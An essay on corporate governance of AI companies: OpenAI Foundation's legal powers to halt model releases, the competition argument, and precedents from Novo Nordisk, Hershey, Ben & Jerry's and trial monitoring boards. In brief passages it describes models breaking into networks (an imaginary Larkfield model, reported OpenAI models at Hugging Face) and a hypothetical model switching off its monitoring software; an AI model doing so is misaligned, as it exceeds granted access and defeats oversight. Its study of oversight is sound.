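Directors may also doubt that stopping would do any good, because they expect a competitor to release something similar next month. This lowers q even if everyone in the company obeys. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such a governing body to quickly take whatever business a restrained company gives up, so they think it would do little for society if only one or two companies had one. Hart and Zingales describe the same difficulty in a market with two companies, where a clean company with higher costs loses its customers to a dirty one. The dirty company may then do more damage than the clean one would have done by becoming dirty itself. They leave open whether it is acceptable to "do bad things yourself if others would do them anyway".

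The strength of the argument from competition depends on the danger. If a company's model breaks into hospital networks because of a flaw in its training, a rival's model without that flaw won't do the same, so withdrawing the flawed model removes most of the risk. If any sufficiently capable model can help someone make a pathogen, one company's halt only delays the danger until a rival releases such a model, although a delay of a few months could be valuable. A danger discovered days before a launch is more likely to be a flaw in one model. In that case the argument is weak, and directors should be suspicious if managers rely on it.

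Even when the danger is common to the whole industry, the argument can lead companies to continue when they would all prefer to stop. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and q is 0.3 if one of them halts and 0.9 if both do. Halting alone would prevent 30 of expected harm at a cost of 50, so a company carries on if its rival does. If its rival has already halted, joining in would prevent another 60, so it halts too. Two sincere boards may therefore both keep going because each is waiting for the other to halt.

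An agreement or a law could solve this problem without changing anybody's values. Fan and Nguyen call the novel structures "conflict-laden" and want corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. That would give some rivals a similar internal check, but it wouldn't cover Google or Meta, which aren't start-ups.

Competition can also make it cheaper to withdraw a product. Hart and Zingales show that the maker gives up little if rivals have pushed prices so low that the product barely makes money. They add that managers and workers might still put the company's survival first. A product is probably hardest to withdraw when it is well ahead of its rivals and about to become very profitable.

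### The Foundation's own money

The OpenAI Foundation is a very large investor in the company it is supposed to restrain. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, or $167 billion in total (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). An override that took 10% off the company's value would cost the Foundation $16.7 billion on paper. That is about 400 years of grants at its 2025 rate of about $41 million a year, though the Foundation will presumably give far more in future.

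Even a sincere director can be reluctant to order a costly delay, because it would take money from the endowment that will pay for medical research or safety work. She would be weighing one part of the charity's good work against another, and that makes the pressure to avoid a delay harder to resist than a simple temptation to make money.

The Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to be cautious about safety only if the company would end up paying for the harm it caused. A disaster could bring lawsuits, lost customers and strict new laws, and the Foundation has an enormous amount of money in this one company. It should therefore be more cautious than a venture capital firm, which can invest in many companies and hope that one or two of them pay for the rest. But if the victims can't trace the damage to OpenAI, or if the profit comes this year and the damage in ten years,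 a director who looks only at the portfolio will approve the model's release.

The other reply is that a charity's duty is to its purpose, not its portfolio. Delaware courts do expect directors to protect a charity's assets, but Aprill and colleagues cite Delaware cases under which those assets must serve the charity's purposes. The Foundation is also exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out 5% a year, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes, so it wouldn't have to meet that requirement after a fall in the share price. In the *Profit or Purpose* episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, Chan Loui asked whether philanthropy should "take their share of that money and go" or follow the purpose, and said that "the purpose is very clear."

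A director might still want to protect the endowment so that she can spend it on the nonprofit's purpose. Hart and Zingales offer an answer, although they were writing about shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman thought that companies should make money and let their owners do good with it. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed is separate from the business, as with a gift to charity, but disagree when the same act produces both the profit and the damage, and nobody can cheaply undo the damage afterwards. For example, the owners of a shop that sells the high-capacity magazines used in mass killings could donate the profits to gun control, but it might be more efficient not to sell the magazines.

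Money often can't undo the harm from releasing a dangerous model, because no grant can recall copies people have already made or bring back anyone the model has helped to kill. A director has a stronger case for protecting the endowment if the harm is small and the company can repair it.

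## What have charitable owners and independent boards done at other companies?

Charities and independent boards held power over ordinary businesses long before they held any over AI companies, and several have had public disputes over that power. The useful facts about each dispute are what power the body held, why it acted, who resisted and what happened.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish nonprofit that funds scientific and humanitarian work, controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reports in *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* that the foundation has about 28% of the company's share capital but 77% of the votes. This is because some Novo shares carry ten votes and others carry one (Novo Holdings, *The Novo Group*).

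In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and in September it announced 9,000 layoffs. The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo from 2000 to 2016, said the board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the market, BioPharma Dive reports. Helge Lund, who chaired the company's board, offered to add a few new directors and keep some continuity. The foundation wanted a bigger change, and on 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lund and six other directors would leave. Lund said the board had taken into account that the foundation held a majority of the votes. On 14 November the shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as chairman of the company's board.

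The foundation took 24 days to remove seven of the eight directors whom shareholders elect. It had tried milder steps first. Sørensen joined the board as an observer earlier in the year, when the company announced that its chief executive would leave, and over the summer he pushed for a quick choice of successor. Lund's side never forced a contested vote, presumably because they were certain to lose.

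Some investors disliked the result. The foundation normally keeps the company at arm's length, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* calls Sørensen's double role a temporary exception. It also says that the foundation's board chooses most of its own new members, under the supervision of the Danish business authorities, so Novo's other shareholders have no say in who controls their company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained on Sørensen's election in November 2025 and again in March 2026 (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). But nobody has managed to reverse the change. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that by November 2026, eight members of Novo's top management had left or announced their departure since spring 2025, and the foundation was still in control.

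This is good evidence that the power to choose directors can be effective. But the foundation stepped in to make the company grow faster, so the case is weak evidence that a charity will put its mission before profit. Rajesh Kumar, an HSBC analyst, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the foundation was behaving rather like an activist investor.

### The Hershey Trust

In 1918 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave most of his fortune to a trust for a children's school in Hershey, the Pennsylvania town he had built around his factory. By 2002 the trust owned about a third of Hershey Foods and had 77% of the votes. That July the trustees announced that they were looking into selling this stake. They said they had a duty to diversify the trust's assets (Education Week, 2002). Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion.

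Former pupils and residents of the town opposed a sale, and so did Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor. On 23 August he asked a local court for an injunction. Judge Warren Morgan held a hearing on 3 September and the next day barred the trustees from committing to any sale while he considered the matter. The appeal court upheld the order two weeks later in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002). The trustees abandoned the sale.

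Morgan's main reason was that nobody could undo a sale. He also thought a buyer would probably cut jobs in the town. He saw no need for the money, since the trust's officers had told his court in 1999 that the school had more income than it could use. He held that an attorney general may ask whether trustees are harming the public interest even when the trust deed allows their actions. The trust's lawyer called this an unprecedented intrusion, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. The appeal court didn't settle that question, because it only had to decide whether Morgan had reasonable grounds for a temporary order.

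In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), law professors Sitkoff and Klick estimate that blocking the sale of Hershey destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65.00 after the trustees abandoned it. Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet* puts the trust's part of the loss at roughly $850 million, which might otherwise have gone to needy children.

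The $2.7 billion figure is based on the share price, so it leaves out the harm that closing a factory would do to the people of Hershey. Still, Sitkoff and Klick have a point that the trust existed mainly for the children, and a candidate for governor had obvious reasons to side with the town. Whoever was right, the charity's own trustees wanted to give up control to diversify the portfolio, and an elected official stopped them. The OpenAI Foundation also has most of its wealth in one company, so its directors could one day find the same argument for diversifying attractive.

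### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would keep control of the brand's social mission. The board's power came from the purchase agreement. The board didn't own Ben & Jerry's and couldn't choose Unilever's directors.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories because doing so was inconsistent with its values. Unilever, its parent company, wanted to avoid the dispute, so in June 2022 it sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, which could then keep selling in the territories. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued a few days later, but a federal judge denied a preliminary injunction, finding no irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December. Timing probably mattered, since Pennsylvania's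 attorney general went to court before the Hershey trustees had signed a deal, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board sued after Unilever had completed its sale.

Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever again in 2024, accusing it of silencing the brand on political questions. While the case was going on, Unilever kept a 19.9% stake in its ice cream brands and spun them off in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new parent, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). The brand's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, joined the lawsuit after the parent company stopped funding it, as McQuiston (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

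The independent directors then lost their seats. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that a new nine-year term limit, applied retroactively, removed three of them, including the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight members had left, and the remaining two both had links to Magnum or Unilever.

The latest ruling came on 21 August 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, and that the two that survived in full are about missed payments. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) adds that a dispute over the board's governance can also go ahead. Castel held that neither the independent directors nor the charity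 had the right to sue on the company's behalf. That holding doesn't establish whether Unilever kept its promises.

Unilever and Magnum also argued on the merits, telling the court that the parent had the final say and that the social mission had to be nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Many people would agree that a social mission doesn't entitle a few directors to take foreign policy positions on behalf of an ice cream company. But in the dispute over the occupied territories, an independent board fairly clearly put a mission before sales, and the sales continued.

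### DeepMind's talks with Google

After selling their London AI lab to Google in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for more autonomy, possibly through a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were working on. The Wall Street Journal reported this in May 2021, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. He said an ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but senior Google executives would fill most of its seats.

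No independent body got any power, so Google didn't have to defy one. The founders presumably had most of their bargaining power before the sale, when they could still have refused it. Once Google owned and funded the lab, the founders could ask for independence or threaten to leave.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive to become chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared the firewall between the lab and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. Any separation between them seems to depend on Google's goodwill and on who runs the lab.

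### Research on foundation-owned companies

Four disputes can't show how charitable owners usually behave. Most of the broader research covers northern Europe, where many industrial foundations (nonprofits that own and control businesses) have existed for decades. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) notes that many successful companies have long been under the complete control of a board that appoints its own members.

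In theory, foundation-owned companies should do badly. The foundation's directors don't personally profit if the company does well, nobody can take it over if it does badly, and it may struggle to raise money from new shareholders. But *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) also points to a foundation's long time horizon, which could help a company that spends heavily on research.

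Foundation-owned companies seem to do about as well as other companies, or better. Slides by Thomsen list several earlier studies, one of which found no difference in stock returns after adjusting for risk. A later study used over 3,000 annual observations of 318 listed companies from 2000 to 2020. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, an account of a talk by Thomsen, reports that the foundation-owned companies in that study were more profitable than family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry.

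In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned companies to study why some foundations do better than others. They measured "managerial distance", the extent to which the arrangements put a foundation's directors in the position of outside owners. At one extreme, the same people might run both the foundation and the company and hardly distinguish between the two jobs. At the other, the foundation's directors would get reports and choices much as a profit-seeking investor would. Companies with more managerial distance performed better, and the result was statistically significant.

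Hansmann and Thomsen's study is weak support for giving an AI company's nonprofit a separate board, though doing so may be right. Their explanation is that distance makes the foundation's directors think like investors, which is good for profits but not obviously good for a mission that requires giving up profits. In the Hershey case, Judge Morgan considered distance a problem. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reports that only four of the 17 trustees lived near Hershey, and that he called the trustees "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve". A board distant enough to judge management coolly can also be too distant from the people it is supposed to protect.

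These correlations also have the usual problems. Founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already doing well, and foundations whose companies failed long ago won't appear in the data. Causation could run the other way too, since a growing company can afford a separate board and may need one to attract investors. Even if foundation ownership does raise profits, that would only show that a company can be under charitable control without losing money by it. None of these studies measures how often a foundation stopped its company from doing something dangerous but profitable.

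### Boards that stop clinical trials

In medicine, a data and safety monitoring board is a small group of outside experts who look at a clinical trial's results while it is still running. Their main job is to notice harm and say when to stop. The doctors treating the patients often don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so the board may be the only group that can see harm building up.

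If the board simply stopped the trial whenever the numbers looked bad, it would stop too often. Suppose one group takes a drug and an equally large group takes a placebo, and they have 225 and 175 cases of cancer. If the drug makes no difference, the gap between the groups will typically be around the square root of the total number of cases, which is √400 = 20. Dividing the actual gap by this figure gives

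z = (225 − 175) / √(225 + 175) = 2.5

If a drug does nothing and the board looks at the data once, chance alone pushes z beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. If the board looks ten times as the cases accumulate, and stops as soon as z passes 1.96, it has about a 19% chance of stopping the trial.

Statisticians therefore set a higher bar before the trial starts. In a common scheme that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, a trial with five planned looks stops at look k if z is beyond

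2.04 × √(5/k)

The z-score needed to stop the trial is 3.23 at the second look and 2.28 at the fourth. A z-score of 2.5 would therefore stop the trial at the fourth look but not at the second, when the board has data on fewer cases.

The best-known use of such a rule was in the Women's Health Initiative, an American study that tested whether hormone pills protect older women from heart disease. In one of its trials, 8,506 women took oestrogen plus progestin and 8,102 took a placebo. The designers mainly feared breast cancer, so they set a boundary for it in advance. They also used an index that combined the most important risks and benefits.

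HealthDay's *Hormone Therapy Trial Halted* reports that the monitoring board noticed some cardiovascular problems in late 1999 and more in 2000 and 2001, but thought the overall picture unclear. It let the trial continue and had the researchers warn the women. On 31 May 2002, after the women had been in the trial for an average of 5.2 years, the breast cancer figures crossed the boundary and the index pointed to more harm than good. Anderson (2007) recounts that the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial about three years early.

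The risk to each woman was small. For every 10,000 women taking the pills for a year, HealthDay reported seven more cardiovascular events, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. CancerNetwork's *HRT Study Stopped Due to Increased Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer* adds eight more blood clots in the lungs, for a total of 31 extra events and 11 avoided ones. A biostatistician on the trial told CancerNetwork that the team had decided beforehand that the rise in cancer needn't be very large to stop the trial. Without that decision, someone could easily have argued in 2002 that eight extra cases in 10,000 didn't justify ending an expensive study.

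At the same review, the board recommended continuing a parallel trial of oestrogen alone because the balance of risks and benefits there was still uncertain, according to the Women's Health Initiative. In 2004, the National Institutes of Health told the women in that trial to stop taking their pills.

A monitoring board usually only gives advice. Fred Hutch's *Early end for HRT clinical trial* (2002) reports that the decision to halt the hormone trial belonged to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the government agency that paid for it. The agency had no sales to lose, so the case doesn't show whether a company would follow a board's advice.

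Drug companies do obey such boards, however, even when it is very expensive. In December 2006 Pfizer stopped developing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent about $800 million, the same day the monitoring board told it that more patients were dying on the drug. The advice was powerful because ignoring it would have been bad for business too. Regulators would have seen the deaths before deciding whether to approve the drug, and patients' families could have sued.

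### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company's governing body could also fix its threshold early. At Larkfield AI, the imaginary company whose model broke into the wrong hospital's network in two of forty test runs, the foundation could have agreed in January that a single such break-in would block a launch. The directors then wouldn't have had to weigh the danger against a $400 million contract in the last week. They could still have lost the vote or given in later, but managers would have had to argue for breaking a rule they had accepted when nothing was at stake. The governing body would also need to receive the test results directly, as a monitoring board does, and not in management's summary.

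Such a rule is harder to write for AI. The designers of the hormone trial knew to watch for breast cancer, whereas a new model may do something dangerous that nobody thought to test. The pills also stayed the same for five years, but engineers can change a model overnight and say that the failed test no longer applies, so a rule would have to specify who repeats the test and how long the launch waits. American AI companies also face little of the outside pressure that made Pfizer comply, since they generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model.

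The ownership disputes are a weaker guide to an emergency because they were about growth, diversification, politics and corporate independence, and the people involved had weeks, months or sometimes years to decide. Even the Novo Nordisk Foundation's 24 days would be too long if a launch were only days away. OpenAI's nonprofit can replace the company's directors without calling a shareholders' meeting, which should save time, but the new directors would still need to learn what was happening.

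Novo's owner also had less to fear from resignations than an AI company's governing body might. Novo had about 78,400 employees in August 2025, just before it announced the layoffs, and it owns factories and patents, so executives who resign can't take Wegovy with them. By contrast, OpenAI's staff could threaten in 2023 to rebuild their work at Microsoft. An AI company may become more like Novo as its data centres and finished models grow more valuable relative to any one employee, but its best researchers can still leave for a rival.

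Ben & Jerry's is the more worrying precedent for a body whose rights come from an agreement with the company. Unilever and Magnum could prevail without winning the argument about the social mission, because the directors' terms could end and a court wouldn't let the directors sue on the company's behalf. Anyone assessing a safety board should therefore find out who can change its membership rules and who can go to court if the company ignores it.

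The Hershey case suggests that courts can act quickly, since Morgan's order came 12 days after the attorney general asked for it. Attorneys general also have some power over AI companies with charitable owners. But Morgan's order kept things as they were, which judges generally prefer to do while they hear a case. An order like that would help if a dangerous model hadn't been released yet, but it would leave the model running if customers were already using it.

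## What can OpenAI's nonprofit legally stop today?

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, its nonprofit would have lost the power to block a model's release and to replace the company's directors. According to Fortune (2025), a new public benefit corporation would have run the whole business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in areas like health care and education. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but had no more say over safety than any other minority stockholder.

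### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI wanted the change largely because investors did. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had led a $40 billion funding round, and OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of it (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). But the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, also had to allow the plan, because they supervise charities in those states.

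In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to hear their objections in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Less than two weeks later more than 30 people, including nine former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to the two attorneys general. A coalition of California charities and unions had already asked for the nonprofit to get a fair price for whatever it gave up, but Hinton and the others objected to it giving up control at all. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, argued that control over how OpenAI develops AGI was so important to the charity's purpose that removing it would breach the directors' duty to the public.

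OpenAI had its own reason to keep some power with the nonprofit. Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, and OpenAI was reportedly considering special voting rights for its board to fend him off. Not For Private Gain points out that founders often use such rights to protect themselves from investors. The rights that let a nonprofit restrain management can therefore also protect management from everyone else, if the nonprofit's directors side with management.

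OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control on 5 May 2025 (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Board chair Bret Taylor credited civic leaders and regulators. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*). A future board could, at least in theory, dismiss the company's leaders again (Axios, 2025, *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*).

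The critics weren't satisfied, because the old company's operating agreement put the mission before profit and the ordinary rules for public benefit corporations don't. Not For Private Gain asked for the new company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, to put the mission first. The attorneys general obtained this only for safety and security decisions. They let the restructuring go ahead in late October, after securing 20 concessions.

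The restructuring agreements are the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, and a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, which has largely the same terms.

### The power over directors

The Foundation controls the company, now called OpenAI Group PBC, through a special class of shares, Class N. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The board can also remove directors.

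Only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but other stockholders can also vote to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's certificate of incorporation, removal takes a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, and the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

A two-thirds vote would be hard to reach without the Foundation. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes no, holders of about nine in ten of the other shares would have to vote yes to reach 66.7%, which is impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation's stake may since have fallen to about 22%, in which case roughly 86% of the other shares would be enough.

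OpenAI Group has nine directors, so angry investors could remove three of them in a year. They couldn't take over the company this way, because the Foundation would choose the replacements, but they could punish directors who had supported an expensive halt. A director who values her seat may consider that before she votes, though she would keep any seat she had on the Foundation's board.

Paragraph 7 lists six things OpenAI Group can't do without the Foundation's written approval:

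- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change its stated mission
- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

These vetoes keep the company from quietly diluting the Foundation's power before a dispute, but none of them concerns a model or a training run.

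The Foundation's directors could still give that power away. Paragraph 2 lets them decide whether to relinquish the Class N stock, which would end the rights in paragraphs 2 and 7. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that materially weakens the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The list doesn't name surrender of the stock. Surrender would presumably count as a change of control, and the directors would have to reconcile it with their duty to the mission, but listing it explicitly would have been safer.

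### The safety committee's authority

Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene directly, but it needs a contract to do so, because OpenAI Group is a separate corporation and the committee has no automatic authority over its managers.

Paragraph 9 requires the two corporations to sign an agreement giving the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, in line with practice before the restructuring. The committee also keeps the authority the nonprofit's board gave it in a resolution of 15 September 2024, which includes overseeing how the company handles safety when it develops and deploys models.

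Paragraph 11 is the most useful in an emergency. It lets the SSC require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The committee can therefore act on a danger that the framework omits, and management can't answer its objection just by pointing out that the model passed. The memorandum also doesn't require the committee to meet any standard of evidence.

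Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's own directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This departs sharply from the normal PBC rule and gives a director who backs a costly halt a strong defence if a stockholder sues.

The committee also needs information. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but under paragraph 10 he may attend all of its board and committee meetings and must receive whatever safety information its directors receive. However, he is entitled only to what management has already told the company's board, so a test result that stays with the engineers won't reach him this way.

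He can ask for more under paragraph 13, which requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research it reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably requires, the Foundation's board decides. This could make up for much of the committee's lack of expertise, if someone knows what to ask for.

Delaware's terms differ only slightly from California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same powers over directors and releases, the same mission-only duty and the same rights for the SSC's chair. Only California requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state. California's paragraph 4 also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, while Jennings described a commitment to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission.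 California's document is a signed agreement that can end only if both sides consent in writing, whereas Delaware's records the commitments on which Jennings based her decision not to object.

### If the committee wants to halt a release

Suppose OpenAI Group plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday its board receives a safety summary in which management recommends releasing the model because it is below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The SSC's chair gets the same summary under paragraph 10 and notices that the engineers left out one set of tests.

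On Tuesday he asks for the missing results and for two engineers to repeat the tests. Management replies that the engineers are too busy. The Foundation's board can overrule management under paragraph 13 by deciding that it reasonably needs the engineers, but it has to meet first, so the committee loses most of a day.

The new tests show that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. On Wednesday the SSC votes to halt the release. Management objects that the model is still within the thresholds, but paragraph 11 allows the SSC to halt a release even then.

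On Thursday management tries a stronger argument. It accepts that the SSC can stop a release for safety reasons, but it calls the fault a product bug, which is management's business. The outcome now depends on paragraph 9 and the wording of the approval contract. OpenAI Group's directors could settle the matter by telling management to comply. Under paragraph 8, they can't consider lost revenue if this is a safety issue, but the two sides disagree about whether it is one.

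If management still intends to release the model, one of the Foundation's two main options is to ask a court to enforce the contract. The Foundation has its own rights under the contract, so it wouldn't have to wait for an attorney general, but it would have to explain a technical dispute to a judge in less than a day. It would also need lawyers who don't work for the company, and Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has any.

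The other option is paragraph 2, which lets the Foundation's board remove directors who won't enforce the halt and appoint others who will, without calling a stockholders' meeting. The new directors can then order management to stop.

They would find it harder to dismiss a chief executive who ignored them. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) cites court papers showing that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the directors who aren't employees. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Eight of OpenAI Group's nine directors aren't employees, so dismissing Altman takes six of their votes, and three of them can block it.

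The Foundation could get around those three by replacing them first, but they also sit on the Foundation's board. That board has ten members, so if it decides by simple majority, the others would need six votes there as well. The only real difference between the boards is that the SSC's chair can vote on the Foundation's but not on the company's. So the supermajority rule is a smaller obstacle to a united Foundation than it first appears, but a divided Foundation would probably be blocked on either board.

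### What the wording leaves open

Thursday's dispute is possible because nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices knows what "safety and security" covers. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, and asks, for example, whether the SSC had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The phrase obviously covers a model that helps someone make a pathogen, but it's less obvious whether it covers a chatbot that makes some users dependent on it, or lobbying against a safety law.

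Paragraph 8 of the memorandum gives a partial answer by including "all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members in that role among safety and security issues. The committee could argue that a matter becomes a safety issue for the company's directors once the committee takes it up. Management could reply that members act in that role only when they stay within the committee's remit. The dispute would then depend again on the board resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI hasn't published either.

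Even on a clear safety matter, the duty to consider only the mission doesn't require directors to be cautious. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it.

He may be too pessimistic, because the restructuring agreements repeatedly mention safety. But a director can easily turn a commercial argument into one about the mission. The Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence on how AGI affects society. So a director who wants to launch can argue that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival, which would be bad for humanity, and she may sincerely believe it. Paragraph 8 bars her from considering the stockholders'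 profits, but she can still reach a decision that benefits them if she bases it on the mission.

The SSC's power to stop training is less certain than its power to stop a release. Paragraph 11 lets it require measures up to halting the release of "models or AI systems", but doesn't mention training. Management could argue that pausing a training run, or withdrawing a model that customers already use, is more drastic than halting a release and so exceeds that limit. The committee would reply that paragraph 9 covers model development as well as deployment, and gives it an approval right over the company's safety-related actions generally. The committee probably has the stronger argument, but its power over training depends on paragraph 9's general wording and the unpublished contract.

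A model can do harm before anyone releases it. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being trained and tested. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that the company uses only internally, and under it OpenAI is supposed to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability until adequate safeguards are in place. But the framework is a company policy, and the Foundation's veto over the company's governance guidelines doesn't obviously extend to it.

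The approval contract could be stronger or weaker than the memorandum suggests. OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments, and must announce material changes to the SSC's authority in advance, though without the 21-day minimum in paragraph 19. It doesn't need the attorney general's consent. Any amendment would be between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, whose boards are almost identical. Paragraph 13 bars anyone from ending the services agreement without the Foundation's written consent. The memorandum doesn't protect the SSC's approval right in the same way, though the contract may.

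Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which left the nonprofit free to decide that nobody should sell it, but they no longer do. Fortune (2025) reports that under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft also keeps rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. The SSC's powers apply to what OpenAI does, and the restructuring agreements don't settle whether Microsoft would have to hold back a model it already had.

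### The case for the structure and the case against

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general during the negotiations, argues that the mission depends on money. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta as much as $65 billion, while many potential investors turned OpenAI down because they couldn't get ordinary shares. If OpenAI fell behind, the most powerful AI would belong to companies that no charity controls, and the nonprofit would control a company that no longer mattered much. On this view, the restructuring gave up profit caps and some control over routine business to keep the nonprofit relevant.

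On its structure page, OpenAI also defends the overlap between the boards as a way to keep the mission and commercial success aligned and "avoid fragmented governance". Jennings, who negotiated for more than a year and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser, said the result "requires primacy for safety and security".

The argument about money is only partly convincing, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, while the Foundation still had its Class N stock and its safety committee. Investors may expect safety halts to be rare and short enough to accept, or they may not expect the Foundation to order an expensive one.

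Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, takes the second view. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit holding control only formally. If so, good legal drafting can't help much, because the directors already have the powers but won't use them.

The Foundation's right to choose every OpenAI director comes from its Class N stock. It would have the same right if it owned 5% of the ordinary shares instead of 26%, although a smaller stake would make it easier for other stockholders to remove the directors it chose. *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (The Week, 2026) suggests that by keeping 26% of the company, the nonprofit in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses the Foundation's share of the profits with its power.

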